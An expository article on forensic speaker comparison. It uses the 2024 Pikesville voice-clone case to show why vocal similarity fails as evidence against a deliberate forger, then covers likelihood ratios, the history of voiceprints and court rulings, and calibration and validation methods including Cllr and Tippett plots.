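# Similarity to genuine samples as evidence when a forger aims for similarity

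## What a comparison with genuine samples is meant to show

Forensic speaker comparison compares a disputed recording with recordings of a known person, to help a court judge whether the same person spoke in both. People make a similar inference when they accept a signature or a voice on the telephone because it closely resembles examples they know to be genuine. They are usually right, because something that isn't genuine seldom resembles the real thing closely by chance. The inference is weaker when somebody could have made the disputed item to resemble the genuine ones, which is now easy to do with speech, using software that imitates a particular person's voice. Some evaluations of AI systems face a related difficulty, because they compare a system's outputs with reference outputs that its training may have taught it to imitate.

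This inference failed in a case from Maryland. In January 2024 a deepfake audio clip spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks about students and local people. The school system put Eiswert on paid leave while it investigated. The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that Alfie Malone, a Baltimore resident, looked up real recordings of the principal on social media, found that they sounded the same, and then reshared the clip. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that former students also declared online that the voice was Eiswert's.

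The voice was a clone. In April 2024 police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. The principal had talked of not renewing his contract. A year later Darien entered an Alford plea, conceding that prosecutors could prove the case but not admitting guilt, and received a four-month jail sentence. According to the statement of facts that a prosecutor read in court, Darien had bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from the year before (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*).

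Malone was right that the clip sounded like the principal. The forger had given the software a genuine recording to copy. The mistake was to conclude from the resemblance that the principal had said the words. A recording can resemble a person's voice without that person having produced it, although for most of the history of recorded sound the resemblance was strong evidence that they had.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of what voices can and cannot reveal about identity, describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and its human original to be the same person on about 80% of trials, but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that a close match between voices is not, on its own, evidence that the apparent speaker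 really said the words. This is slightly too strong, because a close match is still evidence against other people speaking in their natural voices, but it doesn't help distinguish the real speaker from a good copy.

Other kinds of evidence cleared Eiswert. Police linked Darien to the email account that had sent out the clip, and found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning". Accounts conflict about what the audio itself revealed. According to the prosecutor's statement, the media-forensics specialist Catalin Grigoras found traces of AI-generated content. The lawyer Berman, in *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, quotes Grigoras's report as finding "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools", and adds that Grigoras thought someone had added background noise to hide such details. In both accounts, Grigoras concluded that the file was not an unaltered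 recording of a man talking. Berman mentions six major breaks in the signal and a 44-second stretch in which the speaker never takes a breath. None of these findings concerned how closely the voice resembled the principal's.

### From two recordings to a score

The questioned sample is the recording whose source is in dispute. A reference sample is a recording known to come from the claimed source. In the Pikesville case, the viral clip was the questioned sample, and the recordings Malone found on social media served as reference samples.

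Two recordings of the same person never agree exactly. Emotion, tiredness, illness, background noise and age all change how people speak. Yang and colleagues cite a study of Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, which found that her vowels shifted substantially between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Recording conditions add further differences. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, point out that casework often involves a few seconds of noisy telephone speech, and that a mismatch in conditions can make one speaker sound like two. Different people can also sound alike. A comparison therefore has to measure how similar the recordings are, rather than look for an exact match.

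An automatic system measures that degree in stages. It first divides the recording into overlapping slices, typically 20 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures how the sound energy in each slice is spread across frequencies. The traditional procedure that Morrison and Enzinger describe uses about 14 numbers to represent the shape of this spread and adds their rates of change, for a total of around 42 numbers per slice. In current systems, a neural network then combines the measurements from the whole recording into a single list of numbers of fixed length, called an embedding. Engineers train the network to tell apart the speakers in a large collection of recordings, so embeddings from the same person tend to lie closer together than embeddings from different people.

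The last stage compares the two embeddings. A common method takes the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

score = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The result is a similarity score. It rises with resemblance, but it has no probability meaning of its own, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the speaker is the same. Some scoring methods also take account of how the voice compares with a background population, yet Morrison and Enzinger note that the absolute values of those scores are not interpretable either. A bank's telephone line can manage with such numbers, because it only needs a threshold above which it lets the caller in. A court needs to know how strong the evidence is, and for that an examiner has to convert the score by a further step called calibration.

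These systems separate natural speakers very well in good conditions. Yang and colleagues cite one that reached an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard benchmark, VoxCeleb1-O, and a later one that reached 0.39%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. They warn against treating such figures as error rates for a court case, where the recordings may be very different from those in the benchmark. They also cite experiments showing that embeddings retain information about the words spoken, the recording channel and the length of the clip, so a score can change for reasons unrelated to the speaker. The system also works only from the sound and has no information about how that sound was produced.

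### How software copies a voice

Two kinds of software produce a voice clone. Text-to-speech cloning starts from written text and a sample of the target's speech. In a common design, one network reduces the sample to an embedding much like those just described. A second network takes the text and the embedding and generates a moment-by-moment description of the sound, which a vocoder turns into a waveform. Voice conversion starts from a recording of someone else talking. It keeps that person's words and much of their timing, and replaces the qualities that distinguish their voice with the target's. With either kind, the operator decides what the target will appear to say. Neither kind needs much of the target's speech. While the Pikesville investigation was still open, The Banner relayed a report that one minute of speech could be enough for a tool costing five dollars a month, and noted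 that a three-minute video of Eiswert from 2018 was online.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic statisticians express the strength of evidence by comparing how well two competing explanations account for it. These explanations are called propositions. In an ordinary speaker comparison, the same-speaker proposition (*Hs*) is that the known person spoke in the questioned recording. The different-speaker proposition (*Hd*) is that someone else spoke, drawn from the relevant population, meaning the people who could have produced the recording if the known person did not. If *E* stands for the evidence, such as a measurement made on the questioned recording, the likelihood ratio is

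LR = *p*(*E* | *Hs*) / *p*(*E* | *Hd*),

where *p*(*E* | *Hs*) reads "the probability of *E* if *Hs* is true". A ratio above 1 supports the same-speaker proposition and a ratio below 1 supports the different-speaker proposition. The further the ratio lies from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

Morrison and Enzinger illustrate the calculation with pitch, measured as fundamental frequency (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate). They simulate 100 recordings of a known man and 1,000 recordings from a population of adult men, and fit a bell curve to the recordings' average pitches in each set. The questioned voice has an average pitch of 99 hertz (cycles per second). At that value, the known speaker's curve has a height of 0.0279 and the population's curve a height of 0.0089, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.12. Histograms of the same simulated data give ratios of 5.45,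 3.57 or 3.00, depending on the width of the bars. A likelihood ratio is thus an estimate that depends on the data and on the examiner's choice of model.

The ratio says how far the evidence should move a person's opinion, whatever that opinion was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, which is simplest in terms of odds:

*p*(*Hs* | *E*) / *p*(*Hd* | *E*) = [*p*(*Hs*) / *p*(*Hd*)] × LR,

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Morrison and Enzinger imagine a crime on an island with 101 inhabitants, one of whom is the defendant. Before any evidence, each inhabitant is equally likely to be the speaker, so the odds that it was the defendant are 1 to 100. A likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 5 to 100, or 1 to 20. Suppose instead that the court already knows that the speaker is male, as the defendant is, and that half of the other islanders are men. The prior odds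 are then 1 to 50, and the same ratio of 5 raises them to 1 to 10.

In the first version of the island example, evidence five times more probable if the defendant spoke still leaves a probability below 5% that he did. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the evidence. An examiner who has only compared recordings can report the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds depend on everything else in the case and are for the judge or jury to assess.

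### Why similarity needs typicality

The top of the likelihood ratio reflects similarity, which is how well the questioned sample fits the known speaker, and the bottom reflects typicality, which is how common the observed features are among other possible speakers. Two pairs of recordings can therefore be equally similar but have very different likelihood ratios, because the features observed in one pair may be much more common than those in the other.

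Morrison and Enzinger observe that an average pitch of around 120 hertz is ordinary for a man and that 70 hertz is unusual. To see how much this matters, suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that average pitch among men follows a bell curve centred on 120 hertz with a standard deviation of 20, and that any one man's average varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 5. In the first pair of recordings, the known man usually speaks at 120 hertz and the questioned voice is at 122. In the second pair, the corresponding figures are 70 and 72 hertz.

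| | Common pitch | Rare pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Known speaker's usual pitch | 120 Hz | 70 Hz |
| Questioned voice | 122 Hz | 72 Hz |
| Difference | 2 Hz | 2 Hz |
| Height of known speaker's curve | 0.0737 | 0.0737 |
| Height of population's curve | 0.0198 | 0.0011 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 3.7 | about 66 |

A score based only on the difference in pitch would be the same for both pairs. But the second pair is nearly eighteen times stronger as evidence, because few other men have so low a voice. With the island's prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability that the defendant was the speaker is about 4% after the first comparison and about 40% after the second.

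The choice of population matters for the same reason. Morrison and Enzinger vary the population's average pitch in their example while keeping the known speaker and the questioned voice fixed. Raising the average by 10 hertz makes 99 hertz less typical and increases the ratio from 3.12 to 6.68. Lowering it by 10 hertz instead reduces the ratio to 1.88. An examiner normally defines the population by features of the questioned recording that neither side is likely to dispute, such as the speaker's sex, language and broad accent, and has to tell the court which population was used.

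All these calculations assume that the alternative speaker is picked at random from the population and that his voice is unconnected with the reference samples. Any resemblance to the known speaker is then a coincidence, and a rare shared feature is strong evidence because it makes that coincidence improbable. The assumption doesn't fit Darien, who had a recording of the principal and software built to copy it.

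## How forensic speaker comparison moved from matching to likelihood ratios

The idea that a shared feature counts for more when it is rare appeared early in the history of speaker comparison, but examiners then neglected it for decades. It goes back to the sound spectrograph, which engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built in the 1940s. The spectrograph prints a short stretch of speech as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and darker marks where the sound has more energy. During the Second World War, researchers at Bell investigated whether spectrograms could help identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio. C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp described the work in a classified 1944 report, "Voice Print Identification".

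Yang and colleagues, who rely on archival research by the phonetician Angelika Braun, show that Gray and Kopp were cautious. They knew that microphones, emotion and deliberate disguise all alter a voice. They proposed measuring many features together, including pitch, rhythm, pauses and vowels, and having someone check the closest visual match by listening to the original recordings. They also wanted to measure typicality by finding out how often each feature occurred in the relevant population and building a table of probabilities. But the surviving records contain no error rates or blind trials, and the report stayed secret until 1960.

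### Kersta's voiceprints

In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, published a much simpler procedure in *Nature* under the name "voiceprint identification". An examiner placed spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side and judged by eye whether they matched. The procedure required no listening and no population figures. Kersta reported that examiners identified the speaker correctly 99.65% of the time. According to the *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), drafted by the US forensic standards body OSAC, the examiners were high-school students with a week's training, and they could not answer "not sure".

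Kersta's figure came from closed-set experiments, in which the true speaker is always among the candidates and the examiner only has to pick the most similar one. In a criminal case, the police may never have recorded the true speaker, and the most similar suspect may then be innocent. Kersta's result therefore showed that examiners could use spectrograms to rank a handful of candidates, but not how often a stranger's spectrogram would look just as similar.

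Kersta assumed that two people were extremely unlikely to have vocal tracts and articulation habits similar enough to produce indistinguishable spectrograms. Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*, a report on a project to retest his method, notes that nobody had stated this as a testable hypothesis. It also records claims, also unsupported by data, that the method worked even when a speaker was mimicking someone else. If both claims had been true, a match would have ruled out imitation as well as coincidence. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged later told a court that Kersta's tests with mimics resembled parlour tricks.

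Kersta later started a company, Voiceprint Laboratories. In a 1974 article quoted in *“Voiceprint” springs eternal*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he claimed to have processed more than 600 cases for over 75 law enforcement agencies. He also claimed that courts had admitted the evidence at all eighteen trials where experts had testified.

### What the error studies found

Other researchers could not reproduce Kersta's results. Michigan State Police describe a 1968 experiment in which Stevens and colleagues gave observers reference spectrograms of eight speakers and asked them to classify 32 more, some of which came from other people. The observers recognised most of the eight, but they also accepted many of the outsiders as one of the eight. When observers listened to the speech instead, they accepted considerably fewer outsiders. The observers had little training, so the experiment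 was not a fair test of experienced examiners, but it revealed false acceptances that cannot occur in a closed-set test, where every sample comes from a known speaker.

Denes, Bolt and colleagues (1970), in *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms*, reviewed the method for a committee of the Acoustical Society of America because courts had become interested in it. They rejected the comparison with fingerprints. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, they objected that one person can produce visibly different spectrograms of the same words, that two people can produce similar ones, and that error rates vary greatly with the task and the recordings.

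The phonetician Oscar Tosi led the largest test at Michigan State University, with funding from the US Department of Justice. Tosi and colleagues trained 29 examiners and evaluated 34,996 visual comparisons, publishing the results in 1972. The trials varied in whether examiners knew that the speaker was among the candidates and whether the recordings came from a single session or different occasions. The first row below gives the results for the conditions closest to casework, where examiners had to reach a decision every time. The second gives the researchers' estimate of the results if examiners could have declined to give an opinion. The third comes from a 1986 survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners.

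| | False identifications | False eliminations | Comparisons decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan State, forced decisions | about 6% | about 13% | all |
| Michigan State, "no opinion" allowed (estimate) | about 2% | about 5% | 74% |
| FBI survey | 0.31% | 0.53% | 34.8% |

The FBI's low error rates apply only to the one-third of comparisons that examiners found clear enough to decide. They are also less certain than laboratory figures, because in casework it's often impossible to establish who spoke.

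The forced decisions allow a rough estimate of how strong a verdict was as evidence. Suppose the 6% refers to pairs of different speakers and the 13% to pairs from the same speaker. Examiners then declared an identification for 87% of same-speaker pairs and 6% of different-speaker pairs, so the likelihood ratio for an identification was 0.87 / 0.06, or about 14.5. That is useful evidence, but far weaker than the word "identification" suggests. On the island with 101 inhabitants, it would raise the probability that the defendant was the speaker from about 1% to about 13%.

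### The courts and the National Research Council

American judges disagreed about voiceprints from the start. In *People v. King* (1968), Kersta presented the method as about as accurate as fingerprinting, and seven defence witnesses from relevant fields opposed him. Kersta admitted that the process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective. The appeals court reversed King's conviction. In 1974 a federal appeals court in Washington also rejected spectrographic evidence because scientists did not generally accept it. Maine's highest court admitted it in 1978, reasoning that doubts about the examiner's judgement affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether a jury could hear it. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which courts admitted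 voice comparison 22 times and excluded it 15 times.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence for identifying speakers from spectrograms in 1979. Its committee found that neither theory nor representative data adequately supported the method's assumptions about how much one person's speech varies and how much different people's speech overlaps. Errors rose as test conditions came closer to real life, with more noise and less similar recordings. The committee urged great caution. The FBI stopped using spectrograms in court, though one of its scientists told Morrison and Thompson that it kept using them in investigations until 2011. In 2003 a federal judge in Texas excluded spectrographic testimony in *United States v. Angleton* after an extensive hearing on its reliability. Morrison and Thompson found no reported case since then in which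 such testimony survived a challenge under the same federal standard.

### Why verdicts gave way to likelihood ratios

Examiners who gave up spectrogram matching turned to trained listening, acoustic measurement and software, but they still had to choose what to tell a court. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues date the growing use of likelihood ratios from around 2000 in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021).

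The case against verdicts follows from Bayes' rule. An examiner who declares that two recordings come from the same person is making a claim about the posterior odds, and so has to assume prior odds that the court should assess. A verdict also requires a threshold, so a small change in a measurement can turn an exclusion into an identification. All evidence above the threshold receives the same label, whether it is weak or strong.

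Some examiners tried to soften the verdict by saying that the speakers were "likely" or "very likely" to be the same person, but this is still a statement about the speaker and still needs prior odds. British practitioners took another approach in 2007 with the UK Position Statement. They first decided whether the two samples were consistent with having come from one speaker. If so, they assessed how distinctive the shared features were. This brought typicality back, but only after a yes-or-no decision on similarity. Rose and Morrison criticized the Position Statement soon afterwards in *A response to the UK Position Statement on forensic speaker comparison*. In 2015 almost all UK forensic phoneticians replaced the Position Statement with "support statements", which express in words how strongly the evidence supports one proposition over the other.

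Even specialists can easily get this logic wrong. OSAC illustrates the likelihood ratio with an example from the phonetician Phil Rose. If 80% of same-speaker pairs show a given high degree of similarity and 10% of different-speaker pairs do, the ratio is 80 / 10, or 8. But OSAC's printed version says that 80% of the pairs *with that similarity* come from the same speaker, which is the same confusion as in the prosecutor's fallacy.

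### What the European guidelines and ISO 21043 require

In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), whose members are mostly government laboratories, issued a guideline on reporting evidence in all forensic sciences and another on automatic and semi-automatic speaker recognition. Under the general guideline, examiners assess how probable their findings would be if each of two propositions were true. They may rely on expert knowledge where data are lacking, but they must still express each probability as a number between 0 and 1, not with an undefined word such as "rare". They can report the result in words, using a scale on which each phrase corresponds to a range of likelihood ratios.

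ISO 21043 is a recent international standard for forensic science. In a keynote at a speaker recognition conference, Ramos (2026) described the use of automatic systems as strongly aligned with it. He said that using them properly requires likelihood ratios, calibration of those ratios, and validation under the conditions of the case. Practitioners who work without statistical models also cite the standard, because it permits likelihood ratios in verbal form. Both sides thus accept that an examiner should weigh two propositions against each other, but they disagree about whether the weighing has to rest on measured data.

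### The British dispute over expert judgement

In the UK, practitioners mostly listen closely to the recordings and measure selected features by computer. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) defend this approach in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*. They argue mainly that the method cannot be separated from the analyst. Even an average pitch depends on which passages the analyst includes, whether they leave out shouting, and the software settings. Testing each feature separately, for every accent and type of recording, would be unmanageable. They propose testing the analyst's competence instead.

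In a mock case, Brown selected nine pairs of recordings from a government collection of about 100 speakers, and a panel of three chose one pair. In one recording a man reported a crime to a police call handler, and in the other a man asked about buying a car. Kirchhübel analysed the pair as she would a real case and found "moderately strong support" for the same-speaker proposition. Foulkes did his own analysis before reading hers, although he used her edited sound files, and found "moderate support". Both recordings were of the same man. Neither analyst derived their conclusion from a numerical likelihood ratio.

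Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who has long argued for statistical methods, objected in *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023). He suggested that a practical validation set would contain recordings from the upper tens to the lower hundreds of speakers, and that human analysts who could not complete that many comparisons should use automatic systems under human supervision. He also saw no evidence that the two analysts had followed the logic of the likelihood ratio.

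Kirchhübel and colleagues answered in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* that the mock case was one of a portfolio of tests that an analyst would build up over a career. At ten hours or more per comparison, 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker tests would take at least 2,000 hours, and a new type of case could require another set. Many casework recordings are too poor for automatic systems, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal declined to admit automatic evidence in *R v Slade* but did not rule it out for future cases. Kirchhübel and colleagues maintained that the analysts had weighed both propositions, using judgement instead of databases. The analysts reported in words because the Court of Appeal had decided in 2009, in *R v Atkins and Atkins*, that experts without such data should not offer numerical estimates, which jurors might believe had been calculated.

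Morrison is right about the single pair, because an analyst who guessed would pass such a test half the time. Ten correct answers in a row are statistically compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%, while a hundred in a row would lower that limit to about 3%. The portfolio could eventually supply enough tests if analysts publish their failures as well as their successes.

The 2,000 hours are a real obstacle, but the figure is that high partly because each analyst is treated as a separate method. ENFSI laboratories pool the results of many analysts to test a shared method. Kirchhübel and colleagues counted about five sole practitioners in the UK and one firm with four full-time analysts. Together they could divide 200 comparisons and spend about 220 hours each. Pooling would give an average error rate, though, which might not apply to the analyst in a particular case. The argument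 from poor recordings is weaker. A human analyst may do better than software with a recording that is too poor for software, but that needs testing too.

### The Italian objection to calculated ratios

Cenceschi, Meluzzi and Dani raise a different objection in the conference abstracts of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA, 2026). They argue that calculated likelihood ratios are inadequate for Italian casework because the denominator requires recordings from a suitable reference population, which experts cannot collect before a trial. These recordings would have to reflect deep differences between northern and southern speech, a continuum of regional accents, and the style and channel of the recordings in the case. Many experts nevertheless rely entirely on software, which produces a precise number whether or not the reference population is suitable.

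Cenceschi and colleagues add that Italian judges and police prefer absolute figures, and that Italy has no national guidelines for choosing voice experts or writing their reports. They also cite research in which judges and jurors mistook likelihood ratios for probabilities of guilt, although more recent Dutch evidence suggests that professional judges may be improving with experience. They would keep the logic of the likelihood ratio but have experts report it on a verbal scale and explain the uncertainty openly.

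Their criticism of the software is persuasive, since a ratio based on the wrong population can be badly wrong. But a verbal scale doesn't supply the missing population. An expert who calls a feature unusual is still comparing it with some group of speakers, even if only from memory. Morrison and Enzinger note that some auditory practitioners, perhaps most, listen only to the two recordings in the case and otherwise rely on training and experience. The other side then can't examine their reference population. Where data are poor, a verbal scale is better than false precision, but it makes the underlying judgement harder to test.

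### Practice in 2026

The speaker comparison evidence a court receives still depends heavily on its jurisdiction. OSAC lists seven methods of analysis in use and several ways of stating a conclusion, from likelihood ratios to a plain decision that the speakers are the same or different. In a 2019 survey it cites, about 60% of practitioners combined listening with acoustic measurement, and the use of automatic systems had risen considerably since 2011. In the United States, a 2015 terrorism case in New York left the legal status of automatic comparison unresolved because the defendants' plea agreement ended the case before the judge could rule on the question.

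South American practice varies just as much. In the IAFPA abstracts, Vourliotis Alvarenga, Sanches and Moraes report that official Brazilian institutes employ specialists from fields including information technology, engineering and biology, while in Paraguay general crime-scene and laboratory experts do almost all the work. Paraguay's first procedures manual for voice identification from the perspective of speech-language pathology appeared in 2025. It includes estimating likelihood ratios and accounts for speakers who mix Spanish with Guaraní.

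Finnian Kelly and Anil Alexander, whose company develops the speaker recognition program VOCALISE, describe a similar mixture among the program's users in over 30 countries. They find that likelihood ratios work well in practice, particularly when expressed in words, but that users have trouble defining the propositions and obtaining population data that match both the speakers and the recording conditions. There are no unified standards. Kelly and Alexander think the 2015 ENFSI guidelines, which predate cheap voice cloning, need updating, and they report that OSAC's speaker recognition group has been dissolved.

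## Calibration and validation: what makes a likelihood ratio trustworthy

A court needs some reason to believe a likelihood ratio before using it. Software will produce a ratio for almost any two recordings, even ones unlike any its developers tested it on. Before reporting a ratio, an examiner therefore has to calibrate the system by fitting the step that converts its scores into likelihood ratios. The examiner also has to validate the system by checking the ratios it gives for recordings whose speakers are known.

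### From a score to a likelihood ratio

*Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why even scores that take account of typicality can't be used directly as likelihood ratios. Real speech violates the models' assumptions, and there is seldom enough data to estimate all their parameters well. A higher score still gives more support to the same-speaker proposition than a lower one, but one can't tell from the score alone how much more, or even whether the likelihood ratio is above 1.

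To find out, the examiner gathers recordings of many speakers from the relevant population and arranges them into same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. In every pair, one recording should have conditions like those of the questioned sample, such as a noisy telephone call, and the other should have conditions like those of the reference sample. These recordings must be separate from the ones used to train the earlier stages of the system. The system then scores every pair, which gives a set of same-speaker scores and a set of different-speaker scores.

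The simplest way to use them is to fit a bell curve to each set, with the same spread for both. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, the same-speaker scores average 0.5, the different-speaker scores average −1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The two recordings in the case score 0.5. At that score, the height of the same-speaker curve is 0.399 and that of the different-speaker curve is 0.054, so the likelihood ratio is 0.399 / 0.054, or 7.39.

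Because the curves have equal spread, the squared terms cancel when one takes the logarithm of this ratio, and a straight line remains:

ln LR = *a* + *b* × score,

where *b* = (*μs* − *μd*) / *σ*² and *a* = −*b*(*μs* + *μd*) / 2. Here *μs* and *μd* are the average same-speaker and different-speaker scores, and *σ* is the shared standard deviation. In the example *b* is 2 and *a* is 1, so a score of 0.5 gives a log likelihood ratio of 2, and *e*² is again 7.39. The slope *b* sets how fast the evidence strengthens as the score rises. The intercept *a* sets the score at which the evidence is neutral, which here is −0.5, halfway between the two averages.

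Real scores rarely form such neat curves, so examiners usually find *a* and *b* by logistic regression, which works better when the assumptions fail. It finds the line that gives the highest probability to the true answers for all the pairs. Its usual output is a posterior probability, but if the examiner gives the two sets of pairs equal weight, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. The method is also currently used for disputed texts. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes it as "relatively opaque", because it never models the two sets of scores separately. The method's output is therefore not literally one probability divided by another, but Morrison and colleagues justify reading it that way because logistic regression agrees with the bell-curve method whenever the bell-curve assumptions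 hold.

This step needs only two numbers, so a fairly small collection of case-like recordings can be enough. But it cannot restore information that the score has lost. In the earlier pitch example, the score used only the difference in pitch, so it was the same for the common voices and the rare ones. Any choice of *a* and *b* would therefore give both pairs the same likelihood ratio, and a similarity score of that kind has to be replaced.

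### Discrimination and calibration

A system discriminates well if it gives same-speaker pairs higher values than different-speaker pairs. It is well calibrated if those values also correctly measure the strength of the evidence. In a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 10 should come up ten times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs.

Discrimination can be excellent while calibration is poor. Suppose a fault in the software squares every likelihood ratio. The system still ranks all the pairs in the same order, and its equal error rate doesn't change. But a ratio that should be 100 becomes 10,000. With the island's prior odds of 1 to 100, this raises the probability that the defendant spoke from 50% to 99%.

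Squaring is an error of scale, which moves all the ratios too far from 1 or too close to it. The other basic error is a shift, which makes them all too large or all too small. Logistic regression corrects scale through *b* and shift through *a*. Without good calibration, a likelihood ratio "loses its meaning as the weight of evidence" (*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, 2026).

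### Measuring both with Cllr

The usual measure of performance is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalises poor discrimination and poor calibration together. It is half the sum of two averages:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs].

Suppose someone starts with even odds and updates on the reported ratio. The penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability this person then gives to the truth. If the ratio is 3 and the pair comes from the same speaker, the person gives the right answer a probability of 3/4, and the penalty is 0.415. If the ratio is 3 but the pair comes from different speakers, the person gives the right answer a probability of only 1/4, and the penalty is 2. A ratio of 1 always gives a penalty of 1, so a system that always reports 1 has a Cllr of 1.

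The table gives six invented pairs. Versions A and B differ only in the last pair, which the system gets mildly wrong in A and confidently wrong in B.

| Pair | Truth | LR in version A | Penalty | LR in version B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same speaker | 31 | 0.046 | 31 | 0.046 |
| 2 | same speaker | 7 | 0.193 | 7 | 0.193 |
| 3 | same speaker | 3 | 0.415 | 3 | 0.415 |
| 4 | different speakers | 1/31 | 0.046 | 1/31 | 0.046 |
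| 5 | different speakers | 1/7 | 0.193 | 1/7 | 0.193 |
| 6 | different speakers | 3 | 2.000 | 1,023 | 10.000 |
| **Cllr** | | | **0.48** | | **1.82** |

In version A, the same-speaker penalties average 0.218 and the different-speaker penalties 0.746, so Cllr, which is half the sum of these averages, is 0.48. In version B, the different-speaker average rises to 3.413 and Cllr to 1.82, which is worse than a system that always gives a ratio of 1. A single pair accounts for 92% of version B's total penalty. Counting errors would not distinguish the versions, because each has one ratio in six on the wrong side of 1. Squaring every ratio in version A, as the faulty software did, does not change the ranking but raises Cllr from 0.48 to 0.59.

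Logistic regression minimises a quantity very similar to Cllr, according to *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), the manual for a set of calibration software. Fitting *a* and *b* therefore makes Cllr about as small as a straight line can make it on the calibration pairs. Cllr measured on those same pairs will be too optimistic, so a fair test needs speakers the system has not encountered. Where recordings are scarce, examiners hold speakers out in turn. To calibrate the score for speaker A against speaker B, they fit *a* and *b* without any pair that includes A or B, then repeat this for every comparison.

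### How to read a Tippett plot

Cllr reduces the test results to one number, so examiners also draw a Tippett plot, which shows every likelihood ratio from the test. The horizontal axis is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 is neutral, 2 means a ratio of 100 and −2 means 1/100. The curve that rises to the right shows the proportion of same-speaker pairs with a ratio at or below each value. The curve that rises to the left shows the proportion of different-speaker pairs with a ratio at or above each value.

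The heights of the curves at 0 on the horizontal axis are the proportions of misleading results. For the six invented pairs, the height at that point is zero for the same-speaker curve and one third for the different-speaker curve. In version A, the different-speaker curve ends just to the right of 0, at a ratio of 3. In version B, it extends to about 3 on the axis, so a reader can see the confident error.

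Curves that are shallow and far apart indicate good performance. If they cross well away from 0, the ratios have shifted. If both are very steep, the ratios may be too close to neutral. Morrison and colleagues plot artificial results from one system before and after calibration. Before calibration, both curves lie too far to the right and Cllr is 1.068. Afterwards, they cross near 0 and Cllr is 0.698, although the system is no better at ranking the pairs.

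### What the 2021 consensus requires

An examiner still needs to know when a system is good enough for court. Thirteen specialists addressed that question in the 2021 consensus by Morrison and colleagues, and seven more are named as supporters. The consensus covers systems that output numerical likelihood ratios, and its recommendations do not have the force of a formal standard.

A practitioner who follows it tells the court which propositions and relevant population they adopted, and their understanding of the recording conditions. They make calibration the last stage of the system, using data that represent the population and conditions of the case. They then validate the system on pairs of recordings with the same properties, from speakers not used in training. Whether the data are close enough to the case is a subjective judgement. The practitioner has to say so and give reasons, so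 that another expert can challenge it.

The report to the court should include Cllr and a Tippett plot. The practitioner should also check that the ratio in the case lies within the range of the validation results, or only just beyond it. If validation produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, a ratio of 10,000 in the case probably indicates a mistake. Under the consensus, the practitioner should also end the evaluation without comparing the recordings if there are no suitable validation data or the validation results are miscalibrated.

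One recommendation is that the only pass mark for Cllr should be 1, because weak evidence is still evidence. Four independent findings with a ratio of 3 each combine to a ratio of 81, and a court that dismissed each of them for being close to 1 would lose that combined evidence. A well-calibrated system that works badly in poor conditions will mostly produce ratios near 1, which correctly reflects how weak the evidence is. A Cllr below 1 does not prove good calibration, so the plot is also needed. There is also no agreed good value for Cllr. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, looked for one in 136 publications and found that use of the measure depends heavily on the field, with none in DNA analysis.

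The argument for a pass mark of 1 is sound, but it relies on having enough speakers to tell whether calibration is good. Wang and Hughes (2024), in *Balancing validity and reliability as a function of sampling variability*, simulated scores from three generations of speaker recognition technology and varied the number of speakers. The newest system had the best Cllr, but with few speakers, better discrimination often came with less consistent likelihood ratios. When a system separates same-speaker and different-speaker scores widely, few scores fall between them, so the likelihood ratio for a case in that gap is partly extrapolated. An examiner could therefore report quite different ratios for the same recordings depending on which speakers were in the calibration set.

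### Systems tested on the conditions of real cases

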